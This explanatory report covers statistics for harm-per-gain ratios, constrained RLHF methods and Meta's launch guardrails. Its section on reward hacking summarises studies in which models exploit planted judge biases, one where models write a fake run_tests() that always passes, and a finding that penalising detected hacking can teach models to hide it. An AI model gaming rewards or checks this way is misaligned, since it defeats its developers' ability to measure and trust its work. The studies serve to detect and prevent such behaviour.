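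*Real-World Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* (Barr, Guggenbickler and colleagues, 2023) includes an example of how confusing such intervals can be. A hypothetical treatment costs about $348,000 per extra year of life, but the printed 95% interval runs from −$372,322 to $102,390, which seems to exclude the estimate. Because the treatment's health benefit is not statistically significant, the confidence set is unbounded. Here it consists of the values outside the two printed limits, and the data rule out the values between them.

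### Net benefit at an acceptable rate

*Net Health Benefits* (Stinnett and Mullahy, 1998) argues that confidence intervals for cost-effectiveness ratios are inappropriate in many situations, and proposes replacing the ratio with a difference. The difference is a treatment's health benefit minus its extra cost, with the cost converted into health at the most a decision-maker would pay for a unit of health. Many economists convert the health into money instead, which leads to the same conclusions.

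The same method works for harm and gain. Let w be the most harm that someone would accept per unit of gain. The net benefit, in units of harm, is

wG − H

and its standard error is √(w²s_G² + s_H² − 2wc). Nothing is divided by the gain, so the interval stays finite even if the gain is close to zero. When the metric rises and harm falls, the net benefit is positive for every w, and when the reverse happens it is negative for every w. It also ranks Willan's three treatments correctly. At $1,000 per year of life, their net benefits are $4,000, $8,000 and $6,000.

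Since people will disagree about w, the net benefit should be reported for a range of values. For the original example, with a harm of 1.0 and a gain of 2.0, the results are:

| Acceptable rate w (hostile posts per minute) | Net benefit (hostile posts per user per week) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | −1.8 to −0.2 |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | −1.4 to 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −1.3 to 1.3 |
| 1 | 1.0 | −1.1 to 3.1 |
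| 5 | 9.0 | −0.8 to 18.8 |
| 30 | 59.0 | 0.2 to 117.8 |

The new ranking is significantly worse than the old one for anyone who would accept less than about 0.10 hostile posts per minute, and significantly better only for someone who would accept more than about 25. Between those rates, the experiment is inconclusive. These limits are the same as Fieller's, and *Fieller's method and net health benefits* (Heitjan, 2000) shows that the two always match. This is because testing whether wG − H differs significantly from zero is the same test that Fieller applied to each possible ratio.

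Net benefit therefore adds no information, but it makes the uncertainty harder to misread. Increasing the gain's standard error from 1.0 to 1.1 turned Fieller's interval into two unbounded pieces. At w = 0.5, the same increase widens the net-benefit interval only from ±1.25 to ±1.33, which better reflects how little the evidence has changed.

Net benefit can also account for several harms. Willan's formula for multiple health outcomes assigns each outcome its own price. A developer could likewise multiply each harm by its severity weight and subtract the results from wG. The weights would be as contestable as before, but readers could see them and substitute their own.

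### What to report

Readers can check a harm-per-gain ratio, and recalculate it with their own values, if its publishers follow these rules:

- Take the harm and the gain from the same training run or the same randomized groups. For a claim about a training method, repeat the run several times, because testing one finished model on more prompts doesn't reveal how much results vary between runs.
- Give both quantities in absolute units, such as hostile posts and minutes per user per week, along with their starting levels. Percentage changes can go beside these figures but shouldn't replace them.
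- Name the baseline, the dates and the types of content covered.
- Measure several points along the optimization, including some beyond the intended stopping point.
- Report the marginal rate between neighboring points as well as the average rate. This requires more precise data, because neighboring gains differ so little. If two points have gains of 2.0 and 2.5, each with an independent standard error of 0.3, the difference of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.42 and is not significant. Testing both points on the same prompts or users can help. If that gives their errors a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.13.
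- Give intervals for the harm and the gain, their covariance, and Fieller's set for the ratio. If the set is unbounded, print it anyway. Add the net benefit over a range of acceptable rates, especially when either effect could be zero or negative.
- List each harm separately before applying any weights, with the classifier's error rates for both the baseline and the optimized system. For a severe harm that never appeared, give the sample size and the highest rate consistent with finding none.

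## Limiting harm while training is under way

A developer who measures harm during a training run can respond before the run ends. One option is to stop once further gains in the metric come mainly from unwanted behavior. The other is to continue training with a limit on harm that the training algorithm enforces.

### Finding when reward hacking starts

Stopping in time requires knowing when reward hacking begins. That is hard to establish in ordinary training, where the true quality of the answers is unknown and the judge has many biases at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the problem by planting the bias themselves. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a language model scores each answer against a written list of criteria. Their experiment used one judge for this clean score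 and a second judge to look for a single planted feature, such as an answer that praises itself. The training reward was

proxy score = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

where the bonus is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 otherwise. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on general instructions and on health questions. On each dataset they planted four biases in separate runs: certain words, a rigid format, a tone full of good wishes, and self-praise. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs.

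They dated the onset to the first step at which two signals both passed their thresholds. One was the average gap between the proxy and clean scores. The other was the share of top-scoring answers that contained the shortcut, as detected by fixed text patterns. They smoothed both signals over five steps, tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common onset step.

| Dataset and planted bias | Onset step (range across thresholds) | Odds ratio in first 60 steps | Best detector's estimate | Final benchmark score, compared with training without the bias |
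|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 75 | −4.2 |
| Health, words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 86 | −3.0 |
| Instructions, words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 132 | −6.0 |
| Instructions, format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 383 | −6.0 |
| Health, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 454 | −11.3 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 482 | −9.6 |

The gap between the two scores is half the share of answers that earn the bonus, so a gap of 0.10 means 20% of answers earn it. The onset therefore marks when the shortcut becomes common, which is not necessarily when quality starts to fall. Two of the hacked models, those trained on health questions with the tone and word biases, finished slightly above the untrained model's score of 42.8.

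The odds ratio compares how often the shortcut appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers early in training. A value of 1 means no association. Shortcuts with ratios near 1 mostly spread early, while self-praise, which was more common in failed answers, took more than 450 steps to spread. This pattern is rough because it comes from only six runs, but it suggests that developers will get the least warning about biases that tend to accompany good work.

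Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for the onset of hacking. It has access to the prompts, answers, criteria and proxy scores, but not the clean scores, and it can write its own analysis code. Its best version missed the onset by 20 steps on average, and most of that error came from the format run, where the shortcut spread gradually. Claude Code, a general coding agent, missed by 33 to 70 steps, depending on the underlying model. Simpler monitors, which judged a few answers from one step at a time, found no hacking in three of the six runs.

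The agent had the complete log, including everything after the onset, so the test measures diagnosis after the fact, not the ability to stop a live run. All six logs contained hacking, so the scores do not measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

### Predicting the onset before training

Some developers penalize hacking whenever a monitor detects it, but this can train a model to hide the behavior. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) instead tried to choose training plans in which hacking would take over late. They trained models on programming problems with a known loophole. In one version, the prompt says that the function run_tests() will check the solution but never shows that function, so the model can write its own run_tests() that always passes. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploit the loophole.

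Their simulator stores the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack and any other answer for each problem, and does not train a language model. At every simulated step, it draws answers to the scheduled problems, then adjusts the probabilities for all problems by amounts learned from a few real runs. A rewarded hack on one problem can therefore make hacks on others more likely. Repeating the simulation gives a distribution of onset steps.

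Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the results of eight training plans for a 4-billion-parameter model. Its error in the median onset step was 11.3%, and its ranking of the plans had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ranking. Forecasting from five real runs of each plan gave an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67. The simulator could be more accurate than real runs because the onset varies so much between repetitions of the same plan that five runs do not reliably predict the next five.

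How often a model hacked before training was not a reliable guide either, since a model that hacked more at the start sometimes took longer to reach the halfway mark. The order of the problems had a large effect. Deng and colleagues designed several orderings and chose four that did well in simulation. In real training, these delayed the point at which hacking took over by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orderings, and the models solved slightly more problems without hacking before that point. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, made hacking take over sooner. Sampling more answers per problem did too, which gives a rare hack more chances to appear and earn a reward.

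The simulator only works if a detector has already labeled the hacks in earlier runs on the same pool of problems, so it can't predict hacking through a loophole nobody has noticed. Stopping when half of all answers are hacks is also very late. A developer who would tolerate hacking in only 5% of answers needs an earlier forecast, and the reported accuracy doesn't apply to that threshold.

Ending the training run doesn't necessarily end the optimization. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* points out that best-of-n sampling after deployment also optimizes an imperfect proxy. A developer who stops training at the right step and then uses best-of-n sampling with the same reward model therefore moves further along the curve.

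### The price of a harm limit

Stopping gives up all later gains, including any that would have been harmless. Constrained training tries to keep those. Write G for the expected gain of a policy, H for its expected harm and d for the limit. The problem is to

maximize G subject to H ≤ d

The standard method replaces the limit with a charge for harm. The combined objective, called the Lagrangian, is

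L = G − λ(H − d)

where the multiplier λ is the charge per unit of harm and cannot be negative. If the policy with the highest gain already satisfies the limit, λ is zero. Otherwise, λ has to be just high enough to bring harm down to d.

Suppose that the most gain available with harm h is 10√h, and that harm is limited to 4. The Lagrangian is 10√h − λ(h − 4), and setting its derivative with respect to h to zero gives λ = 5/√h. Because gain rises with harm, the best policy uses the full allowance of 4, which gives a gain of 20 and a λ of 2.5.

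That multiplier is also the shadow price, the extra gain available per unit increase in the limit. The best gain under a limit of d is 10√d, which grows at a rate of 5/√d, or 2.5 when d is 4. Raising the limit from 4 to 4.1 therefore raises the gain from 20 to about 20.25. The multiplier equals the shadow price for any smooth frontier, the curve of the highest gain available at each level of harm. When the limit binds, loosening it moves the policy along the frontier, so the gain grows at the frontier's slope. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero makes λ equal to that slope.

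The inverse of the shadow price is the marginal harm per unit of gain. Here it is 1/2.5, so the last unit of gain adds 0.4 units of harm. The average is 4/20, or 0.2. A constrained run that settles at its limit therefore also provides an estimate of the marginal rate, in the units of its reward and harm models.

### When a price and a limit pick the same policy

Training algorithms usually find the penalty weight λ by trial and error, raising it while measured harm is above the limit and lowering it while harm is below. In the example, a weight of λ leads to harm of 25/λ², so a weight of 1 gives harm of 25, a weight of 5 gives harm of 1, and a weight of 2.5 gives harm of 4, which is the limit. Fixing λ at 2.5 from the start would produce the same policy as fixing the limit at 4.

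This equivalence depends on the frontier being concave, so that each extra unit of harm brings less gain than the one before. If the frontier has a dent, some policies are the best choice under a limit but not at any price. In this invented example, a developer can produce only three systems:

| System | Harm | Gain | Gain minus harm × 1 | Gain minus harm × 2 | Gain minus harm × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
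| A | 1 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 14 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 9 | 26 | 17 | 8 | −1 |

With a harm limit of 4, B is the best system. But B beats A only if the penalty per unit of harm is below 1.33, and beats C only if it is above 2.4, so no penalty selects B. C wins if the penalty is below 2, and A wins if it is above 2. An algorithm that adjusts the penalty to meet the limit would keep switching between A and C.

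Mixing the systems would remove the dent. If A produced five-eighths of the answers and C the rest, average harm would be 4 and average gain 16, which is better than B. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) draw the corresponding distinction for language models in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*. The problem is concave when the optimizer can choose any probability distribution over answers, but not when it must adjust the parameters of a neural network. A limit on average harm can still be weak, because three-eighths of the mixture's answers come from C, which has more than twice the permitted harm.

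### Training language models under a limit

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced constrained training of chat models. Crowdworkers ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, instead of weighing the two in a single verdict as in ordinary preference data. They also labeled every answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model scores harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below zero.

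"Safe RLHF" aims to keep the harm score of every possible answer at or below zero. Because reinforcement learning can't readily guarantee that, the method instead limits the average harm score, with an adjustable margin for strictness, and adjusts the multiplier on that limit during training. The paper reports applying the method to Alpaca-7B in three rounds, with new labels collected in each round and adversarial prompts added from the second round on. On the paper's evaluation prompts, the share of answers that crowdworkers labeled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges rated the final model 364 Elo points higher than the original for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness.

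Both qualities improved, so neither was traded for the other. Alpaca-7B was far from the frontier, and new data probably contributed much of the improvement. A comparison with seven fixed penalty weights for harm, from 0.01 to 100, is better evidence about the limit itself. Very low and very high weights improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 worked better, but in GPT-4's evaluations they still improved the model less than the multiplier that changed during training.

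Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, put the limits on the rewards. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the model's reply matched the wording of a human reply, and another measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. An average of other measures of quality and diversity stood in for the true objective. As training pushed up either reward alone, this average rose and then fell. They call the reward level at the peak a proxy point. The best levels for the two rewards combined differed from their separate peaks because the rewards are correlated.

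The most successful method holds both rewards at these levels while keeping the policy as close as possible to the starting model. Its multipliers can go negative, which pushes a reward back down if it overshoots. This method beat ordinary training with fixed weights, even though the researchers had picked those weights from ten trial runs. Its results also held up better when they trained for three times as long. Setting the limits 10% higher or lower gave worse results, so the method depends on measuring the peak well. All versions need some access to the true objective, for example by pausing training to ask human evaluators.

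In both projects, a multiplier that changed during training did better than fixed weights, although on a concave frontier the right fixed weight should do equally well. Dai and colleagues may have missed that weight because the seven they tried were far apart, or the frontier may not be concave everywhere. Moskovitz and colleagues add that even training with the optimal multiplier, fixed from the start, is not guaranteed to reach the constrained solution.

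### Guarantees that hold only on average

Safe RLHF limits the average harm score across answers, so very safe answers can offset harmful ones. If 90 answers score −1 and ten score 9, the average is zero and the policy meets the limit, even though a tenth of its answers are harmful.

A second kind of averaging is over training steps. Standard theory guarantees that the average of all the policies visited during training approaches the solution, but a developer deploys only the last one. Li and colleagues explain the difference with a simple game in which one player adjusts x to raise the product xy and the other adjusts y to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0, but if each player moves in proportion to the other's current value, they circle it and drift slowly outward. A policy and its multiplier can circle in a similar way. Li and colleagues damp the motion by basing each update on a prediction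 of the next one. They prove that the last policy then converges to the optimum if the policy can represent every distribution over answers, and to a point near the optimum if it is a neural network.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, got rid of the moving multiplier. They charge a fixed price, but only for harm above the limit:

maximize G − λ · max(H − d, 0)

With the square-root frontier and a limit of 4, any penalty above 2.5 per unit of excess harm leads to harm of exactly 4, because each unit beyond the limit adds more penalty than metric gain. A penalty of 2 is too low and leads to harm of 6.25. The same rule can also select points inside a dent in the frontier. Among the three systems above, it selects B at any penalty over 2.4, since A and B incur no penalty and C is penalized for five units of excess harm.

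The developer doesn't need to know the shadow price, only to set a penalty weight λ above it. Pandit and colleagues prove that a large enough λ keeps average harm above the limit as small as one likes. The optimizer will choose a policy over the limit only if its extra reward offsets its penalty, so the excess harm is at most the range of possible rewards divided by λ. (Their theorem uses the largest absolute reward in place of the range, which understates the bound by up to a factor of two if rewards can be negative.) In practice they use a moderate λ chosen by experiment, so the guarantee may be too loose to matter. They acknowledge that their limit still applies to average harm, not to each answer.

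In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, their model's answer was more harmless 677 times and Safe RLHF's was 455 times. For helpfulness, the counts were 602 and 503. They replaced both the cost model and the penalty, so these results can't show which change helped.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two other successors that strengthen the guarantee. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on expected cost with a guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the trained model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model generates text.

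### Limiting the share of prompts that get worse

A chance constraint limits how often something bad happens instead of how bad things are on average. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) apply one to fine-tuning a model for a new task, which can weaken its refusals of harmful requests. They pair each of 5,000 prompts with a safe answer and measure how far fine-tuning has lowered the log-probability of that answer. The constraint allows this drop to exceed a threshold τ on at most a share α of the prompts.

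A rule that at most 2% of prompts may get worse by more than 0.1 catches failures that a limit on the average drop can miss. If 40 of 1,000 prompts get worse by 1 and the rest do not change, the average drop is 0.04, which is within a limit of 0.05. The rule is still broken, because 4% of prompts got worse by more than 0.1.

A count of violations changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient for training. Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a smoother quantity that is never smaller than the count. In their experiments, at most 5% of prompts (α) may drop by more than 0.1 (τ), and each prompt with a drop of x contributes max(1 + 10(x − 0.1), 0), which simplifies to max(10x, 0). They therefore require the average drop, counting improvements as zero, to be at most 0.005. This guarantees the 5% limit, because if more than 5% of prompts dropped by over 0.1, the average would exceed 0.005. But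 the requirement is far stricter than the 5% limit, and it still limits an average, although improvements on some prompts can't offset losses on others.

At each step, the algorithm makes the ordinary fine-tuning update if it satisfies the constraint. Otherwise, it changes the update by the smallest amount needed to satisfy the constraint. It estimates the constraint from small batches of prompts, so sampling noise can still cause violations.

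The researchers tested it on three models and three tasks, with harmful examples making up half of the fine-tuning data. The table shows results for Qwen-3.5-4B on school mathematics problems. Harm is the share of answers to 700 harmful prompts that a classifier judged harmful, and gain is the rise in accuracy. SafeGrad is a rival method that adjusts updates when the task and safety objectives conflict.

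| Training | Harmful answers | Accuracy | Added harm per point of accuracy, since the aligned model | Added harm per point of accuracy, since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model, before fine-tuning | 35.0% | 17.0% | | |
| Chance constraint | 36.0% | 26.7% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| SafeGrad | 49.5% | 54.2% | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 63.7% | 63.3% | 0.62 | 1.56 |

Each further point of accuracy came with more harm than the last, as on a concave frontier, although these are three different methods, not stages of one run. The 0.10 is very uncertain because the standard deviation across the three repetitions of the constrained run was about 5 points for harm and 11 for accuracy. The added harm could easily be zero. The constraint also prevented most of the available gain in accuracy. On two easier classification tasks, it kept harm about as low, and accuracy came much closer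 to the best.

A constraint that only keeps a model from getting worse leaves its existing faults in place. The aligned version of Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 78.6% of the harmful prompts before fine-tuning. With the constraint, the rate stayed between 77.6% and 79.4%, so the constraint worked as intended, but the model was still unsafe.

### Optimizing against the harm model

All of these methods optimize against a harm score, so Goodhart's law applies to that score too. If the policy drifts toward answers that are more harmful than the harm model rates them, measured harm falls. An algorithm that adjusts the multiplier λ during training will then lower it, putting more weight on metric gain while the harm score is inaccurate.

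Learned scorers become less reliable as training proceeds. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared a proxy reward model's preferences with those of a gold model. The two agreed on 75.91% of pairs when the policy's answers resembled the proxy's training data, but on only 58.10% when they did not, where guessing would give 50%. Answers of the second kind became more common during training. A cost model trained on similar comparisons probably has the same weakness. The paper's remedy gives the lowest possible value to any word choice that the training data would not support. This keeps the policy where the proxy is more reliable, though the proxy still disagrees with the gold model on about a quarter of pairs there.

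A harm model can also flag harmless answers. Pandit and colleagues had human experts check 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF model. Safe RLHF's cost model passed only 94 of them as safe and flagged at least 628 that the experts considered harmless. It seemed to react to alarming words. One flagged answer was a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". False alarms like these make a harm limit stricter than intended, so the policy avoids harmless answers and gains less on the metric.

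Collecting new labels on the policy's latest answers, as in Safe RLHF, helps the harm model stay accurate as the policy changes. Even so, Safe RLHF's harm model, called the cost model, classified 95.6% of answers correctly in the first round but only about 85% in the second and third, after the researchers had started adding adversarial prompts. The finished policy's answers therefore still need fresh human labels, because a successful constrained run ends with measured harm at or below the limit even if the harm model is wrong.

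## The limits that companies have applied to launches

Technology companies usually decide whether to release a new model or ranking change based on an A/B test, a randomized experiment in which some users get the change while others keep the current product. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes the *decision rules* many companies use, which are standard procedures for choosing what to launch based on an experiment's results. Few companies publish their rules, but leaks, court testimony and some technical papers have revealed parts of them.

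### How guardrails work

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes Spotify's launch rule, which combines four kinds of metric. Success metrics are the ones a team wants to improve. Guardrail metrics must not worsen by more than a set margin, and deterioration metrics should not worsen at all. Quality metrics check the experiment itself, for example whether the two groups have the expected sizes. In one example, a team tries to increase the minutes of music people play. Podcast minutes are a guardrail metric, so that the extra music doesn't replace podcasts, and the share of users whose app crashes is a deterioration metric.

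Guardrail tests and deterioration tests place the burden of proof on different sides. A change passes a guardrail only if the data rule out a loss larger than the margin. It fails a deterioration test only if the data show that there was a loss. Suppose that podcast minutes appear to fall by 0.4% and the margin is 1%. With one-sided tests at the 5% level, the results depend on the standard error:

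| Standard error (percentage points) | Largest loss the data allow | Guardrail test | Deterioration test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2% | Fails | Passes |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | Passes | Passes |
| 0.2 | 0.7% | Passes | Fails |

Spotify applies both tests to its guardrail metrics. The margin therefore mainly allows for uncertainty, because a precise enough experiment would flag any real loss, even one smaller than the margin. The choice of test matters most for harms, which are usually harder to measure than usage. A company that tests harms only for significant deterioration will approve many harmful changes because its measurements are too imprecise to detect the harm.

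Each guardrail also makes it more likely that a harmless change will fail. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of clearing each of five guardrails and the results are independent, it has only a 33% chance of clearing all five. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore adjust an experiment's design for the number of guardrails, which in practice means recruiting more users.

Small permitted losses can add up over many launches, because each test compares a change with the current product rather than with a fixed starting point. If every launch may add 0.5% to the number of hostile posts people see, 100 launches could add 65%.

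Companies often discuss a change that crosses a guardrail instead of rejecting it. InfoQ (2021) reports that Airbnb's system flagged about 25 experiments a month, of which the company stopped about five after review. *AgentX* (2026) describes AI agents that test changes to an industrial recommender. Its guardrails combine several business objectives into one "exchange score", and a change that moderately worsens a guardrail can still go ahead if its gain is large enough. *Neutral Is Not Free* (2026) proposes that a central board decide how much expected metric loss the company will accept in return for faster development. The board could judge a launch by its worst metric or by a weighted sum of its losses, where the weights are exchange rates that the board has chosen in advance.

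A guardrail can apply to either side of the harm-per-gain ratio. A growth team's proposal may have to stay within a limit on hostile posts, while a safety team's proposal, which aims to reduce harm, has to stay within a limit on lost engagement or revenue. The best-documented examples are safety proposals at Meta, which was called Facebook until 2021.

### Posts that users called "bad for the world"

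*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that Facebook had to choose in 2020 between a stronger and a weaker version of a change to its feed. The company had asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world, and posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated bad. A team then trained an algorithm to predict which posts users would consider bad and move them down the feed.

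In early tests, demoting objectionable posts made them less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. The company calls each opening a session, and executives watch the number closely. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," the team wrote in an internal summary. The team next tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. This version left more objectionable posts in people's feeds than the first, but it did not reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it.

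The approved version reduced harm with no measured loss of engagement, so its approval is weak evidence of how much engagement the company would give up. The decision not to use the stronger version is better evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the strong version cut views of bad posts by 30% and sessions by 0.5%, while the weak one cut views by 10% and left sessions unchanged. The strong version would then lose an average of 0.017% of sessions for each percentage point cut from views of bad posts, but 0.025% for each point beyond the first 10. By choosing the weak version, the company would show that it was unwilling to lose 0.025% of sessions per additional point. The published account gives no actual figures, so the real rate is unknown.

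Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, replied that no News Feed change "is ever solely made because of its impact on time spent", and that the people who had talked to the reporters had no authority over such decisions. His first point may be true, but engagement could still have decided this case. The team said it tried a different approach because sessions had fallen.

### Reshares and "meaningful social interactions"

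In 2018, Facebook redesigned its feed to increase *meaningful social interactions*, or MSI. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz describe the internal point system behind MSI. A like earned one point. A reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Multipliers adjusted the points according to whether the users were friends, strangers or members of the same group. Without the multipliers, a post with 100 likes would earn 100 points, while one with ten likes and ten significant comments would earn 310.

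Facebook's researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. They focused on a part of the algorithm called downstream MSI, which boosted a post if people further along a chain of reshares seemed likely to comment on or share it. In early tests, reducing this boost for civic and health posts helped limit false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020.

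Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending the change to other kinds of post. In an April 2020 memo about her briefing of Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, she wrote that he was open to testing the idea, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

This condition works like a guardrail with an unstated margin, since "material" could mean a loss of 0.1% or 5%. The choice of metric is a bigger problem, because it led the guardrail to protect some of the activity that the safety team wanted to reduce. A false post that attracts 40 significant comments adds 1,200 points to MSI before the multipliers, and slowing its spread loses many of those points, even if nobody misses the post. Facebook could have lessened this problem by excluding interactions with posts it judged false or abusive.

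Limiting the change to civic and health posts also meant relying on software to recognize them. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal Facebook post, describes a month-long test that included removing the boost from all posts in several countries at risk of violence. One reason was that the software for identifying civic posts had low coverage in many of those countries, so civic posts it missed would have kept their boost. Facebook planned to track inflammatory content and misinformation alongside MSI and sessions, to find measures to use in crises.

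In response to Hagey and Horwitz, Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president, said that no algorithm can avoid all risk of spreading posts that offend or hurt someone, and that the company had a team to reduce such effects. Andy Stone, a spokesman, denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions. Neither reply concerns the condition in Stepanov's memo. But in August 2021, Facebook announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political content. Backstrom said the downsides of relying on engagement for sensitive topics outweighed the benefits. The company was apparently willing to give up more engagement for some topics than for others.

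### A revenue limit on removing scam ads

Horwitz (2025), reporting for Reuters on internal Meta documents, found that in the first half of 2025 the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the manager in charge wrote, adding that the allowance also had to cover legitimate ads that the team blocked by mistake. Stone told Reuters that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection document and was not a hard limit.

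According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems calculated at least a 95% chance of fraud. If those predictions are accurate, banning 20 advertisers right at the threshold would remove 19 fraudsters and one honest business. The threshold balances the two kinds of error only if wrongly banning one honest advertiser is about as bad as letting 19 fraudsters continue. Meta charged likely scammers below the threshold more in its ad auctions. According to Stone, tests of this policy showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue.

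In a second investigation, Horwitz and Engen Tham reported that a special team had cut scams and other banned ads from 19% to 9% of Meta's advertising revenue from China during the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. In May 2025, staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month, mostly under protections that Meta gave its large Chinese partner agencies. When one employee asked whether the company would punish those agencies, another answered no, because "the revenue impact is too high". Staff instead proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the $28 million.

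Stone said that the China team was always meant to be temporary, that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide, and that the figures for the account closures were not final. *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025) reports Stone's claim that user complaints about scam ads had fallen by well over 50% in 15 months. Meta may therefore have made real progress while still limiting how much it would pay for further progress.

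### What a cap on lost gain allows

Each of these Meta rules limits how much engagement or revenue the company will give up, but none limits how much harm may remain. The same cap may let the company remove nearly all of a small harm but leave almost all of a large one in place.

For scam ads, the calculation is simple. Let c be the cap as a share of total revenue, s the share of revenue that comes from harmful ads, and q the share of the lost revenue that came from harmful ads instead of legitimate ones. If no other advertiser takes the empty space, the largest fraction of harmful advertising that the team can remove is

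c × q / s

The table uses Meta's 0.15% cap and assumes that the team never blocks a legitimate ad, so q is 1.

| Harmful ads as a share of revenue | Most the team can remove | Harmful ads left, as a share of original revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 100% | 0% |
| 1% | 15% | 0.85% |
| 3.9% (scam ads with higher legal risk) | 3.9% | 3.74% |
| 10.1% (Meta's estimate for all banned ads in 2024) | 1.5% | 9.95% |

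The third row comes from a Meta document that put revenue from scam ads with "higher legal risk" at $3.5 billion every six months. Removing $135 million of that would leave nearly $3.4 billion. If half of the lost revenue came from legitimate ads blocked by mistake, the team could remove only 1.9% of these scam ads instead of 3.9%. Stone called the 10.1% estimate in the last row "rough and overly-inclusive". Meta also told Platformer, the newsletter that published *Meta has a scam problem*, that fraud brought in less than 10% of revenue, but gave no alternative figure.

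The team could probably remove more than these calculations suggest, because advertisers bid against each other for space and Meta can sell a removed scam ad's space to the next bidder. If other advertisers replaced 90% of the lost revenue, the team could remove ten times as much within the cap, or about 39% of the $3.5 billion. Meta also planned to reduce banned ads from 10.1% of revenue to 7.3% by the end of 2025. Without any replacement, that 2.8-percentage-point reduction would cost nearly 19 times the cap. The plan and the cap are compatible only if other advertisers replaced most of the revenue, other teams did much of the work, or the cap was as flexible as Stone says.

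Revenue also measures the harm only indirectly. Scammers presumably expect to take more from their victims than they spend on ads, so each dollar of scam ad revenue probably corresponds to more than a dollar of losses. In internal documents, Meta compared the revenue with its own legal costs. It expected fines of up to $1 billion, and according to one document, six months of revenue from the legally riskier scam ads almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement. According to the same document, leadership had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this was company policy.

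Outside researchers found that hiding toxic posts on Facebook reduced time spent by roughly 0.13% for each 1% of toxicity removed. At that rate, a company willing to lose at most 1% of time spent could remove only about 8% of toxicity.

Meta did set one goal in terms of harm in February 2025, when its managers decided to "maintain the % of global harm" that came from China. This limited only China's share, so scams from China could double if scams doubled worldwide. Rob Leathern, a former Meta executive, suggested to Lazarus that platforms drop advertising partners whose violation rates stay above a threshold. His rule would limit the remaining harm as a share of each partner's ads, regardless of lost revenue.

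### Launch decisions disclosed in 2026

In August 2026, former Meta data scientist George Volichenko testified in court about a similar decision on Instagram's "Take a Break" feature, which suggests a ten-minute pause after a long session. He said that only about two in every 1,000 teenagers using Instagram each week had adopted its tools against excessive use. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in* that Volichenko told the jury Meta had considered turning the feature on by default but decided that the trade-off with core metrics was not desirable. Staff feared large declines in those metrics, which several levels of managers would have had to explain to their superiors.

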